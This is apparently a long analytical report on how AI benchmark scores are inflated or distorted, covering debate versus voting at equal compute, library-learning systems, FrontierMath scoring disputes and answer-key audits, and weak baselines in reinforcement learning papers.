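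This is good evidence that the 2023 finding does not hold for every model, but the size of the gain depends on the starting point. GPT-OSS-120B's first responses averaged only 527 tokens, because the prompt asked for short, separate steps. The loop then generated nearly 11,000 more tokens per problem, mostly to answer its own checking questions. A simpler loop that used the key but did not pass the model's checking notes to the next attempt gained 18.5 points, less than the loop without the key. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from letting a reasoning model think for longer, which it could also have done in its first response.

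For the older models, majority voting worked at least as well as the loop. With Qwen2.5-32B, a majority vote over ten samples gained 5.6 points, while the loop gained 3.7. The two methods used about the same amount of compute if the samples were as long as the loop's first responses.

Averaged over all the models, an earlier version of the loop corrected 10.8% of wrong first responses and made 3.9% of right ones wrong. By the formula above, a loop with those rates raises a model's accuracy if it starts below about 73% and lowers it if it starts above that.

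### Unequal computation

A procedure can avoid the answer key entirely and still get an unfair advantage, if it makes many calls and the baseline makes one.

Multi-agent debate is a well-studied example. Several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's responses and answer again, usually for two or three rounds, and then the program takes a majority vote. Huang and colleagues repeated a well-known debate experiment with GPT-3.5 on the whole GSM8K test set. A single response scored 76.7%, and three copies with two rounds of debate scored 83.0%. But the debate used nine responses, and a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

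*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found the same pattern with five copies each of two small models. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.1% alone, 90.3% with the best form of debate and 94.0% with a vote over five independent answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.9%, 81.3% and 87.3% in the same three settings. Voting also used fewer model calls than debate.

They also offered a mathematical explanation. In their model, each copy keeps a count for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to its count. When it receives another copy's answer, it adds one to that answer's count. Suppose the counts are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so the chance of answering correctly is 60%. The copy then receives one response, which is also right with probability 60%. Its new chance of answering correctly is 4/6 if that response was right and 3/6 if it was wrong, which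 averages (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3)/6 = 60%. This process is a martingale, meaning that a copy's chance of being right can rise or fall but its expected value stays the same. On this account, the benefit comes from the vote, and discussion adds nothing on average.

The proof assumes that the copies count answers and ignore arguments, but people who favour debate expect it to work because good arguments persuade more than bad ones. The proof therefore explains the experiments well but doesn't show that debate must fail.

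Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting on 23 open-weight models. On 100 GSM8K problems, average accuracy was 87.9% for a single response, 91.2% for three copies debating for three rounds, and 91.0% for a vote among nine responses. Debate and voting made the same number of calls and generated about the same amount of text, but each copy in a debate also has to read the others' responses. Including that reading, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting across the tasks.

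A bug had made debate look worse in their first results. Debate transcripts grow each round, and for five models that write at great length they exceeded the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle at once. The models then returned empty answers, which the checker marked wrong. In some debates with seven copies, at least 93% of one model's final answers were empty. With larger windows, debate's average deficit against voting shrank from 1.84 points to 0.06. On the hardest problems, the researchers found that a limit had favored debate by cutting short the responses in the vote. Debate's apparent lead disappeared when they removed it.

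Other comparisons are less one-sided:

- *Remember and Reweight* (2026) gave debate a memory of past problems and weighted the copies by confidence. It beat a vote with the same nine calls on average for all three models tested.
- *MADIAVE* (2025) found debate ahead by 87.91% to 86.69% at ten calls each, on a task of inferring product attributes.
- *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.
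- Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate among small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as isolated self-correction, for equal or lower accuracy.

Debate can evidently beat voting in some forms, but usually by much less than the comparison with a single response suggests.

### Libraries that nobody borrowed from

Extra computation is harder to spot when it happens outside the attempts that a paper counts. In *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied three systems that build a library of reusable tools or lemmas (small proved results) while solving problems. The systems' developers had reported gains of 8.7 to 11 points and attributed them to the libraries.

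LEGO-Prover, for example, turns informal proofs into formal ones that a computer can check. Its developers compared it with a simpler method, Draft-Sketch-Prove, at an equal number of proof attempts. But LEGO-Prover also runs background processes that write and revise lemmas, and these did not count as attempts. In all, it used 6 to 14 times as much computation per attempt as Draft-Sketch-Prove. TroVE, which writes small Python functions, generated 15 solutions per problem, while its baseline generated 5.

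Berlot-Attwell and colleagues matched the computation by cutting LEGO-Prover's attempts and by giving TroVE's baseline 15 solutions:

| System and model | Usual comparison (library system, baseline) | Similar computation (library system, baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| LEGO-Prover, o3-mini | 27.8%, 19.4% | 15.3%, 19.4% |
| LEGO-Prover, GPT-4o | 29.3%, 23.1% | 23.8%, 23.1% |
| LEGO-Prover, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0%, 8.2% | 15.7%, 8.2% |
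| TroVE, Llama 3.1 8B, MATH algebra | 36.3%, 34.6% | 36.3%, 40.1% |
| TroVE, CodeLlama 7B, MATH algebra | 29.1%, 21.8% | 29.1%, 26.7% |

The first two LEGO-Prover rows come from small subsets of its benchmark, so their exact values are uncertain. The third system, AgentOptimizer, did not beat its baseline even before correction, although it cost several times as much.

LEGO-Prover kept a clear lead with Llama 3.1, and TroVE kept a smaller one with CodeLlama. To test whether its library of lemmas explained LEGO-Prover's lead, the researchers stopped it from sharing lemmas between problems. It then scored 30.9%, no worse than before. Across five models, LEGO-Prover had retrieved nearly 1,600 lemmas for its successful proofs, and at most five of them appeared in more than one proof. Its advantage with Llama 3.1 was real, but reusing lemmas did not explain it. Comparing methods at equal computation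 tests whether a procedure is worth the computation it uses, but testing the explanation for its advantage requires an ablation like this one, which removes a single component.

### How far repetition moves a score

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) measured the effect of repetition on much harder problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult, mostly unpublished problems whose answers are nearly impossible to guess. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 of them and counted the problems solved at least once:

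| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

Each doubling added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that the curve would level off below 50%. As a check, it ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems the model had never solved, and every attempt failed. This rules out there being many unsolved problems that need only a little more luck, but it doesn't rule out very small chances of success. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, the model needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it.

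Repeated attempts raised the figure by 17 points with no change to the model. With an oracle loop, GPT-5's reported score would have been close to 46%. A user with a new problem would have got 29%, plus whatever part of the difference a vote or a verifier could recover.

Pooling 127 runs of many models brought the share of problems solved at least once to 57%. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs, so a new tool added more than further repetition did.

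The experiment also had two harness problems. Epoch AI's usual token limit had cut GPT-5 off on 3% of problems, and a run with ten times the limit scored 29% instead of 25%. Since the limit affected only 3% of problems, part of that four-point difference must be chance. In addition, a bug made GPT-5 run at medium reasoning effort instead of the high effort Epoch AI had intended. All these figures date from October 2025 and no longer show what AI can do on FrontierMath, because stronger models and a corrected problem set have followed.

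### When search counts as ability

Search without an oracle is a real ability of the system that performs it. Someone who needs a problem solved has no reason to care whether the answer came from one long response or a vote over 40 short ones, as long as the price is acceptable. Reasoning models also make the distinction between a single response and a search less clear, since one response can contain several attempts and a review of each.

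The signal used to select an answer should be one that would exist for a problem whose answer nobody knows, which rules out the benchmark's answer key. A vote, a trained verifier, a short program that counts the divisors of 360, and a proof checker all qualify. Evolutionary proof search can therefore use a proof checker any number of times.

A fair claim specifies the whole system and how much compute it used. PaLM-540B with a 40-response vote solved 74.4% of GSM8K, but it would be wrong to present the rise from 56.5% as an improvement in PaLM. Comparisons between models need the same procedure and the same amount of compute on both sides. A claim that a new procedure is better needs a comparison with a plain vote using the same number of tokens, or with best-of-n where answers are too varied to vote on. For debate on GSM8K, that means reporting 91.2% next to the 91.0% that a vote achieved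 with less than a third of the tokens.

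## FrontierMath: disputed scores and later repairs, December 2024 to June 2026

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models had little room left to improve on GSM8K and MATH. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a review of the benchmark by the consultancy Digital Applied, more than 60 mathematicians helped build it, and each of the six models tested at launch solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Less than two years later, the best score on its hardest tier was close to 100%.

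Much of that rise was real progress. But during the same period, OpenAI and Epoch AI published scores for one model that differed by a factor of three, connection failures counted as wrong answers, and an audit found errors in 42% of the problems.

### The problems and the harness

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student. In 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, which covers research-level mathematics. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, most Tier 4 problem writers are professors or postdocs who spent some weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a problem with a checkable answer.

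The first version of FrontierMath had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4 as samples, and tests models on the remaining 290 and 48, which are private. One problem therefore changes a model's score by about a third of a percentage point in Tiers 1 to 3 and about two points in Tier 4.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the harness in unusual detail. The model can think at length and run Python programs. It submits its answer as a Python function called answer(), which takes no input and returns a number or other mathematical object of the type named in the prompt. This avoids most of the problems with extracting answers from boxes and closing sentences, because the checker doesn't have to search the model's prose. It also allows answers that would be awkward to write out, such as a large matrix.

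The harness sets several limits:

- Each program, including the submitted function, may run for 30 seconds.
- The Python tool keeps nothing between calls, so the model has to define its variables again each time.
- At 660,000 tokens the model must submit an answer, and at 1,000,000 the conversation ends. Tokens that the model reads count as well as those it writes.

OpenAI paid for most of the work on FrontierMath. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI remained free to test any company's models and publish the results. But it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, and even then did not explain who could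 see the data. Many contributing mathematicians had not known about the arrangement.

### 32% or 11%

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved about 25% of FrontierMath. When it released the smaller o3-mini in early 2025, it reported that the model solved over 32% on the first attempt with high reasoning effort and a Python tool. Epoch AI tested o3-mini at high effort in its own harness and got 11%.

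Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's tests, suggested that the gap might be due to OpenAI using a more powerful harness, more compute or a different set of problems. Others suggested that OpenAI had tested a better internal version of the model. OpenAI also had access to the solutions, so its models might have benefited from them.

The different problem sets can explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's 32% may have come from a set of 180 problems dating from November 2024, while Epoch AI's 11% came from the 290 private problems of February 2025. These scores correspond to about 58 and 32 solved problems. Suppose that the larger set contained all of the smaller one except the ten problems that Epoch AI had made public. The difference in problems would explain the most if all 32 problems solved in Epoch AI's test were among the older ones and o3-mini would also have solved the ten public ones.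 It would then have scored 42 out of 180, or 23%, about nine points below OpenAI's figure.

A better harness is a plausible explanation, but access to Python cannot fully explain the difference because Epoch AI's harness also provides it. Keeping variables between Python calls or letting programs run for an hour might have helped, but OpenAI did not say whether its harness did either.

The evidence that the high-scoring o3-mini run used more compute is more direct. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had the written reasoning from that run and described it as extremely long, with the model catching many of its own errors and backtracking until it was confident of a solution. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. Epoch AI's own limit at the time was probably 100,000 tokens per problem, since it raised the limit tenfold later that year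 to the present one million.

OpenAI's own figures varied in the same way. The announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave one score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. With eight attempts per problem, o3-mini reached only 20%. Epoch AI's 11% is close to the lower of OpenAI's scores, so the two organisations disagreed less about the model than the headline figures suggest.

The suggestion that OpenAI tested a different internal model is hard to check. It was at least partly true for o3, since nobody outside the company could use the model OpenAI announced in December. For o3-mini, separating the effect of the model from the effects of the harness and compute budget would have required running the released version in OpenAI's harness with a stated budget, and no such result appeared.

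Access to the solutions is equally hard to test for these two models, but Epoch AI later compared newer OpenAI models on problems that the company could and could not see. By March 2026, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* sets out, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*:

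| Model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what leaked solutions would produce. The ten-point difference on Tiers 1 to 3 suggests an advantage, but its standard error is about 7.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty. A stronger test would compare OpenAI's models with another company's on the same split, since only the difference in difficulty should affect the scores of a model without access.

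OpenAI's high score for o3-mini relied on far more reasoning than ordinary users could get, and the choice of problems cannot explain the whole gap. OpenAI did not disclose the token budget, the design of the harness or the exact relation between the tested and released models, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed to the rest of the gap.

Both o3-mini scores may have been accurate, but comparisons with later models depend heavily on which one is used. Epoch AI measured GPT-5 at 29% in October 2025. That is a large improvement over Epoch AI's 11% for o3-mini, but compared with OpenAI's 32%, GPT-5 appears slightly worse than a small model from the beginning of the year.

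### Token limits and failed requests

Epoch AI's changelog for version 1 shows how much can go wrong even when one careful organisation runs every test itself.

On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold because models were exceeding the old limit increasingly often. GPT-5's score had risen about four points after such an increase, partly by chance. Epoch AI then reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. This was a sensible use of money, but it left older scores under the smaller budget. In a chart that combines the two groups, any gain from the larger budget looks like an improvement in the newer models. The error is small if an older model rarely wrote 100,000 tokens, but larger if the limit often cut it off.

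Failed requests could also count as wrong answers. Epoch AI reaches most models through an API (the interface that lets one program call another). When it tested two of Google's Gemini models soon after their release, an unusual number of requests failed, and it retried each affected problem at least ten times before marking it wrong. Epoch was more rushed when it tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. If a Tier 4 request timed out or the network failed, it scored the problem without retrying, usually as wrong.

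The first two columns of figures below are Epoch AI's, and the others follow from them:

| Run | Problems with API failures | Reported score | Score without those problems | Score if the model had solved them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 21 of 290 | 10% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 10 of 290 | 38% | 39% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 48 | 19% | 20% | 25% |
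| Grok 4, Tier 4 | 8 of 48 | 2% | 3% | 19% |

The last column is a limit that no model was likely to reach. If the failures were random, the column before it is the best estimate, and the failures lowered each model's score by only about a point. The true loss may have been smaller, because requests are more likely to time out on hard problems that the model would have failed anyway. As with marking errors, the same failures would lower a stronger model's score by more.

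Epoch AI handled DeepSeek-V3.2 better. The model's host had a very high error rate, so Epoch AI tested the model on 100 random problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and retried each problem until the run finished. The standard error is about 1.7 times what it would have been with all 290 problems, but no failed connection was scored as a wrong answer. Epoch AI later reran Gemini 2.5 Pro with the larger token budget. Every request went through, and Epoch AI removed the model from its list of affected runs.

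GPT-5.2 Pro timed out so often in January 2026 that Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website instead. The model solved 15 of 48, or 31%, against a previous record of 19%, but the harness had changed as well as the model. How much the website matters is hard to say, but Epoch AI had already tested the earlier GPT-5 Pro both ways. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that each run solved six problems, or 13%, and that together they solved eight. Only four problems were solved in both runs, so the results varied considerably despite the equal scores. GPT-5 Pro then held the record by one problem, ahead of a Google model that Epoch AI had also tested through an app.

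### Who hosts the model

To protect FrontierMath's private problems, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, an American hosting company, instead of DeepSeek's own service, which would have been the natural reference. To find out how much the host affects scores, Epoch AI ran several open models through many hosts. It used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, so the results do not measure the effect on FrontierMath.

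Epoch AI ran each combination of model and host four times, retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong. Every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts rejected requests when they received too many, and responses that took more than ten minutes timed out. Occasionally a model repeated the same passage until it hit the token limit. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B needed more than 32,000 tokens for these questions, and several hosts did not allow that many, so Epoch AI had to leave those hosts out.

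The hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a new model, than the established Qwen3. New models often arrive with software faults that the hosts fix over the following weeks, which is also when interest in testing them is highest. A model's first independent score is therefore more likely to be too low than a later one, and a rerun months later can show an improvement even if the model has not changed.

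Length limits and timeouts should lower scores more on FrontierMath than on GPQA-Diamond, because FrontierMath problems require much longer reasoning. But Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment to show how each host would affect a score. For published results, it normally retries until the errors are gone.

### Two faulty problems in January 2026

While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the checker, and the saved answers were still usable, so Epoch AI regraded them and gave the point to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2.

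The other fault was in the problem's wording, and it was harder to fix because the models had answered the wrong question. Epoch AI corrected the text and reran the problem, but only for models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. With 48 problems, that threshold required at least five correct answers, so models with four or fewer were not retested.

The exclusion lowered a weaker model's score by at most one problem, or 2.1 points, and most weaker models would probably have failed the problem again. Still, the rule can only widen the gap between strong and weak models. An evaluator that reruns a repaired problem only for the top models should list it as untested for the others.

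One of the public sample problems also had an error in its statement. Several models gave 281718171540, the correct answer to the problem as worded, but received no credit. Epoch AI did not change those scores because the public set is only for illustration.

### The audit

The January repairs affected two of the 48 Tier 4 problems. Four months later, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. According to 量子位, OpenAI had found more errors than expected during its own testing. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one.

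The corrected benchmark appeared on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 problems, 42% of the original set. According to Digital Applied, earlier human reviews had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correction.

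This many errors could survive because a problem that takes a specialist several days to solve also takes a specialist several days to check, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from seeing the problems. Even one of the published sample problems contained a meaningless formula for about four months before a reader pointed it out.

Strong models made a much larger review feasible, but they may also have biased it. If a model flags a problem because its answer differs from the key, the audit will find errors mainly where that model was right and the key was wrong. It will tend to miss errors that the model and the problem's author both made. The mathematicians could reject incorrect flags, but they were less likely to notice a problem that neither model had flagged.

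### GPT-5.5 before and after

The most striking difference between the two versions is in GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score at the highest reasoning effort, which Digital Applied gives as 35.4% on version 1 and 72.5% on version 2. Epoch AI's changelog lists the repairs but not their effect on any model's score. However, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which reports Epoch AI's results from its standard harness, puts GPT-5.5 at about 75%. These sources support the rough size of the rise well, but not the exact figures.

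A score of 35.4% is 17 of the 48 private problems. Version 2 keeps the two public Tier 4 problems and has 41 private ones. A score of 72.5% is exactly 29 out of 40, whereas 30 correct answers out of 41 would give 73% and 31 would give 76%. This suggests that one problem went unscored.

| GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| After removing seven problems it had failed | 17 of 41 | 41% |
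| If it also solves the 12 corrected problems at the same rate as the other 29 | 24 of 41 | 59% |
| If it also solves all 12 corrected problems | 29 of 41 | 71% |
| Version 2, as reported | 29 of 40, or 30 or 31 of 41 | 73% to 76% |

The fourth row shows the most that the repairs can explain, assuming that GPT-5.5 had received no credit for any removed or corrected problem and then solved every corrected one. If it solved 30 or 31 problems on version 2, at least one or two of them, respectively, must be unchanged problems that it had failed before, and those successes could only have come from a new run. If it solved 29, the repairs are just enough to explain the count.

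GPT-5.5 had helped to find the errors, which may have affected how many of the 12 corrected problems it could solve. If it flagged problems where it disagreed with the key, the corrected ones would be mostly problems it could already solve, and a result near the fourth row would not be surprising. If the flags had little to do with its own answers, the third row is the better guess, because a model that had solved at most 17 of the other 29 problems seems unlikely to solve all 12.

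Variation between runs can easily account for the rest, since each of GPT-5 Pro's two runs solved two problems that the other missed. The harness may also have changed. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) lists 51.7% as OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5 on Tiers 1 to 3 at its release in April, and the 35.4% for Tier 4 is from the same month. If the Tier 4 figure also came from OpenAI, the comparison is between two evaluators as well as two versions.

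On either assumption, the repairs account for most of the rise, somewhere between 23 and 35 points. Epoch AI could narrow that range by publishing GPT-5.5's score on the 29 unchanged problems in each run, which would reveal nothing about the problems.

Corrections could explain more of the change in other results. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research, went from 48% to 75.6%, or from 23 problems to 31. The 12 corrections could account for all eight additional successes, although the system's first score came from a run without the compute limits that applied to other models. On Tiers 1 to 3, corrections could account for almost any change in score. GPT-5.5 scored 51.7%, or 150 of 290 problems, and 123 corrections could in principle have raised that to as much as 96%.

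### What a repair leaves intact

Digital Applied reports that Epoch AI found every model scored higher on version 2, while the rankings were similar. We would expect this if most errors prevented every model from getting credit, since such errors lower all scores in the same proportion. If 42% of the problems are faulty in this way, a model that solves 90% of the sound ones scores 52%, and one that solves 60% scores 35%. The ranking is still correct, but both scores are too low, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 17.

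The order of models can still change if the errors affect them unequally. A problem's author may overlook a special case and put the wrong answer in the key. A weak model that overlooks the same case then gets credit, while a stronger model that notices it does not. Repairs can also change the gap between two models without changing their order. GPT-5.5 trailed the AI co-mathematician by six problems on version 1 and by one or two on version 2, if both were close to the reported figures. When two models score nearly the same, their order is unreliable even before a repair. GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 on Tiers 1 to 3 of version 2 by 87.7% to 87.0%, a difference of two problems out of 285.

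Faulty problems distort trends over time more, because they put a ceiling on scores and progress appears to slow as models approach it. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Epoch AI's *AI in math* still lists that estimate, and also says that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. The audit later left 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 unchanged, also 57%. The exact match must be partly coincidence, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a flawed problem. But many problems that had looked too hard for AI were probably impossible for anyone to get right.

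After the repair, comparing scores across versions of the benchmark distorts progress in the opposite direction. To show Anthropic's rapid progress, The Decoder notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June, but the Opus score is from version 1 and the Fable score is from version 2.

The conclusion holds after a rough correction for faulty problems, which made up 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. Even if Opus 4.5 failed all 19 because of their faults, it solved no more than about 16% of the other 31. That leaves a rise of over 70 points attributable to better models and larger budgets. A rise of only 20 points between the two versions would not by itself show that a model had improved.

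### Scores on version 2

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* prints the same prompt and token limits as before the audit, so results that Epoch AI itself obtains on version 2 should be comparable with one another. The newest Tier 4 scores come from September 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model. The table combines them with the June scores that Digital Applied collected:

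| Model | Tier 4, version 2 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 78.0% | Digital Applied |
| AI co-mathematician | 75.6% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.1% | Digital Applied |

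OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. Taking the best of several runs raises a model's score slightly, and more so if it had more runs. 量子位 gives Claude Fable 5 90.2%, one problem higher than OpenAI does. With 41 problems, a score near 88% has a standard error of about five points, so the ranking in the middle of the table is unreliable. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems, four more than the Fable models did.

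Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated. Across all runs, AI models have now solved every problem in it at least once, and GPT-6 Astra solved the last one. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. The full set of solutions also supports the repaired answer key, since no problem remains on which every model's answer is marked wrong. Harder tests can still separate the strongest models, which Tier 4 no longer does. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a set of 68 open problems with a fixed budget for each, on which Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored zero.

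## Weak baselines in reinforcement learning papers, 2025

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers trains a model on problems that come with an answer key. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, say 16, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model to make solutions with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

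A paper that proposes a new reinforcement learning method usually claims a gain over the starting model. The training also teaches answer format, so the same prompt and checker can suit the trained model better than the starting model. The baseline score is then too low, even if the trained model's score is accurate.

### How far a score moves without any training

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They used MATH-500 and two contests, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40, and changed one part of the setup at a time:

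| What changed | Largest effects on a model's score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, 20 runs | 5 to 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | up to 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster, five tried | up to 8 points |
| Evaluation software, two packages | 0 points for one model, 4.5 for another |

The seed is the number that starts the model's random choices, and top-p limits those choices to the most likely words. Hochlehnert and colleagues call the 5 to 15 points across seeds standard deviations, which cannot be right for the larger values. On 30 problems, the standard deviation between runs is at most 9.1 points if the answers vary independently, and their own AIME results mostly show 3 to 7. The larger figures are probably the difference between a model's best and worst runs. A single run on AIME is weak evidence, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs.

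Higher temperatures gave better scores on average but also more variation between runs. Because the best setting differs from model to model, giving two models the same temperature can put one at a disadvantage, so the paper advises tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model.

The hardware effect is the most surprising, since the model and settings were the same on every cluster. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, which can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and so change the rest of the response. Turning off the randomness (temperature 0) does not remove the problem. According to the code repository for the paper *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), reproducing temperature-0 results exactly requires the same type of GPU and the same division of work between GPUs. Some of the 8-point difference must still be chance, because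 the best and worst of five ten-run averages would typically differ by three to six points on AIME even on identical machines.

Lowering the limit on output length also reduced scores. Most models did best when the prompt included a mathematical instruction inside their own chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Omitting the template did the most harm to models trained to follow instructions, but base models, which have had no such training, sometimes do better without it.

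Papers that proposed new training methods differed in nearly all of these settings. Among the 21 models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, the temperature ranged from 0 to 0.7, the output limit from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs per score from 1 to 64.

### Published scores, measured again

Hochlehnert and colleagues then ran the published models in a single setup, with ten runs for each contest and settings tuned for each model. Several of the models started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by its much larger R1. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured some of the same models again, averaging 32 runs. These are the AIME 2024 scores:

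| Model | Score in its own paper | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point | | 28.7% | |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

Open-RS3 loses almost all of its gain. The fault here was in the trained model's score, which was 16 or 17 points higher in the original paper than in either later measurement.

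Hochlehnert and colleagues classed STILL-3's improvement as not significant, which seems too strict given their own figures. STILL-3's average is 6 points above the starting model's, or about 2.6 standard errors counting only the variation between runs. Tu and colleagues got a lower score, which suggests the true gain is nearer 3 points, and 30 problems are too few to say much more.

Tu and colleagues compared seven published AIME 2024 scores with their own measurements. Six of the published scores were higher, and the average difference across all seven was about 5 points. On other benchmarks, five of seven published scores were lower than the new measurements. Some of the papers used a different kind of average, so the differences do not come from the sampling settings alone.

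### Baselines 15 points too low

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, examined seven popular papers from 2025. One trained a model on a single example, three rewarded a model for its own confidence, and one, *Spurious Rewards*, used random rewards. Chandak and colleagues compared the scores these papers reported for their models before reinforcement learning with the official figures for the same models or with those from *A Sober Look*. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores. In quite a few cases, the model's score after reinforcement learning was still below the official or *A Sober Look* figure for the original model.

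Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists several suspected causes of the weak baselines: temperatures of 0 or 0.1, prompts without worked examples, and an answer format for GSM8K that the starting model did not follow.

Chandak and colleagues ran no models themselves. They acknowledged that some official figures came from prompts with worked examples, so the comparison was not fully fair to papers that had used none. They argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples, which require no training.

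The table compares MATH-500 baselines from *Spurious Rewards* with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. It also includes one from *Mirage or Method?*, a later paper by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) that was not among the seven:

| Starting model | Baseline in the training paper | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% (Shao and colleagues) | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% (Shao and colleagues) | 51.7% |
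| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% (Shao and colleagues), 40.8% (Wu and colleagues) | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% (Shao and colleagues) | 3.3% |

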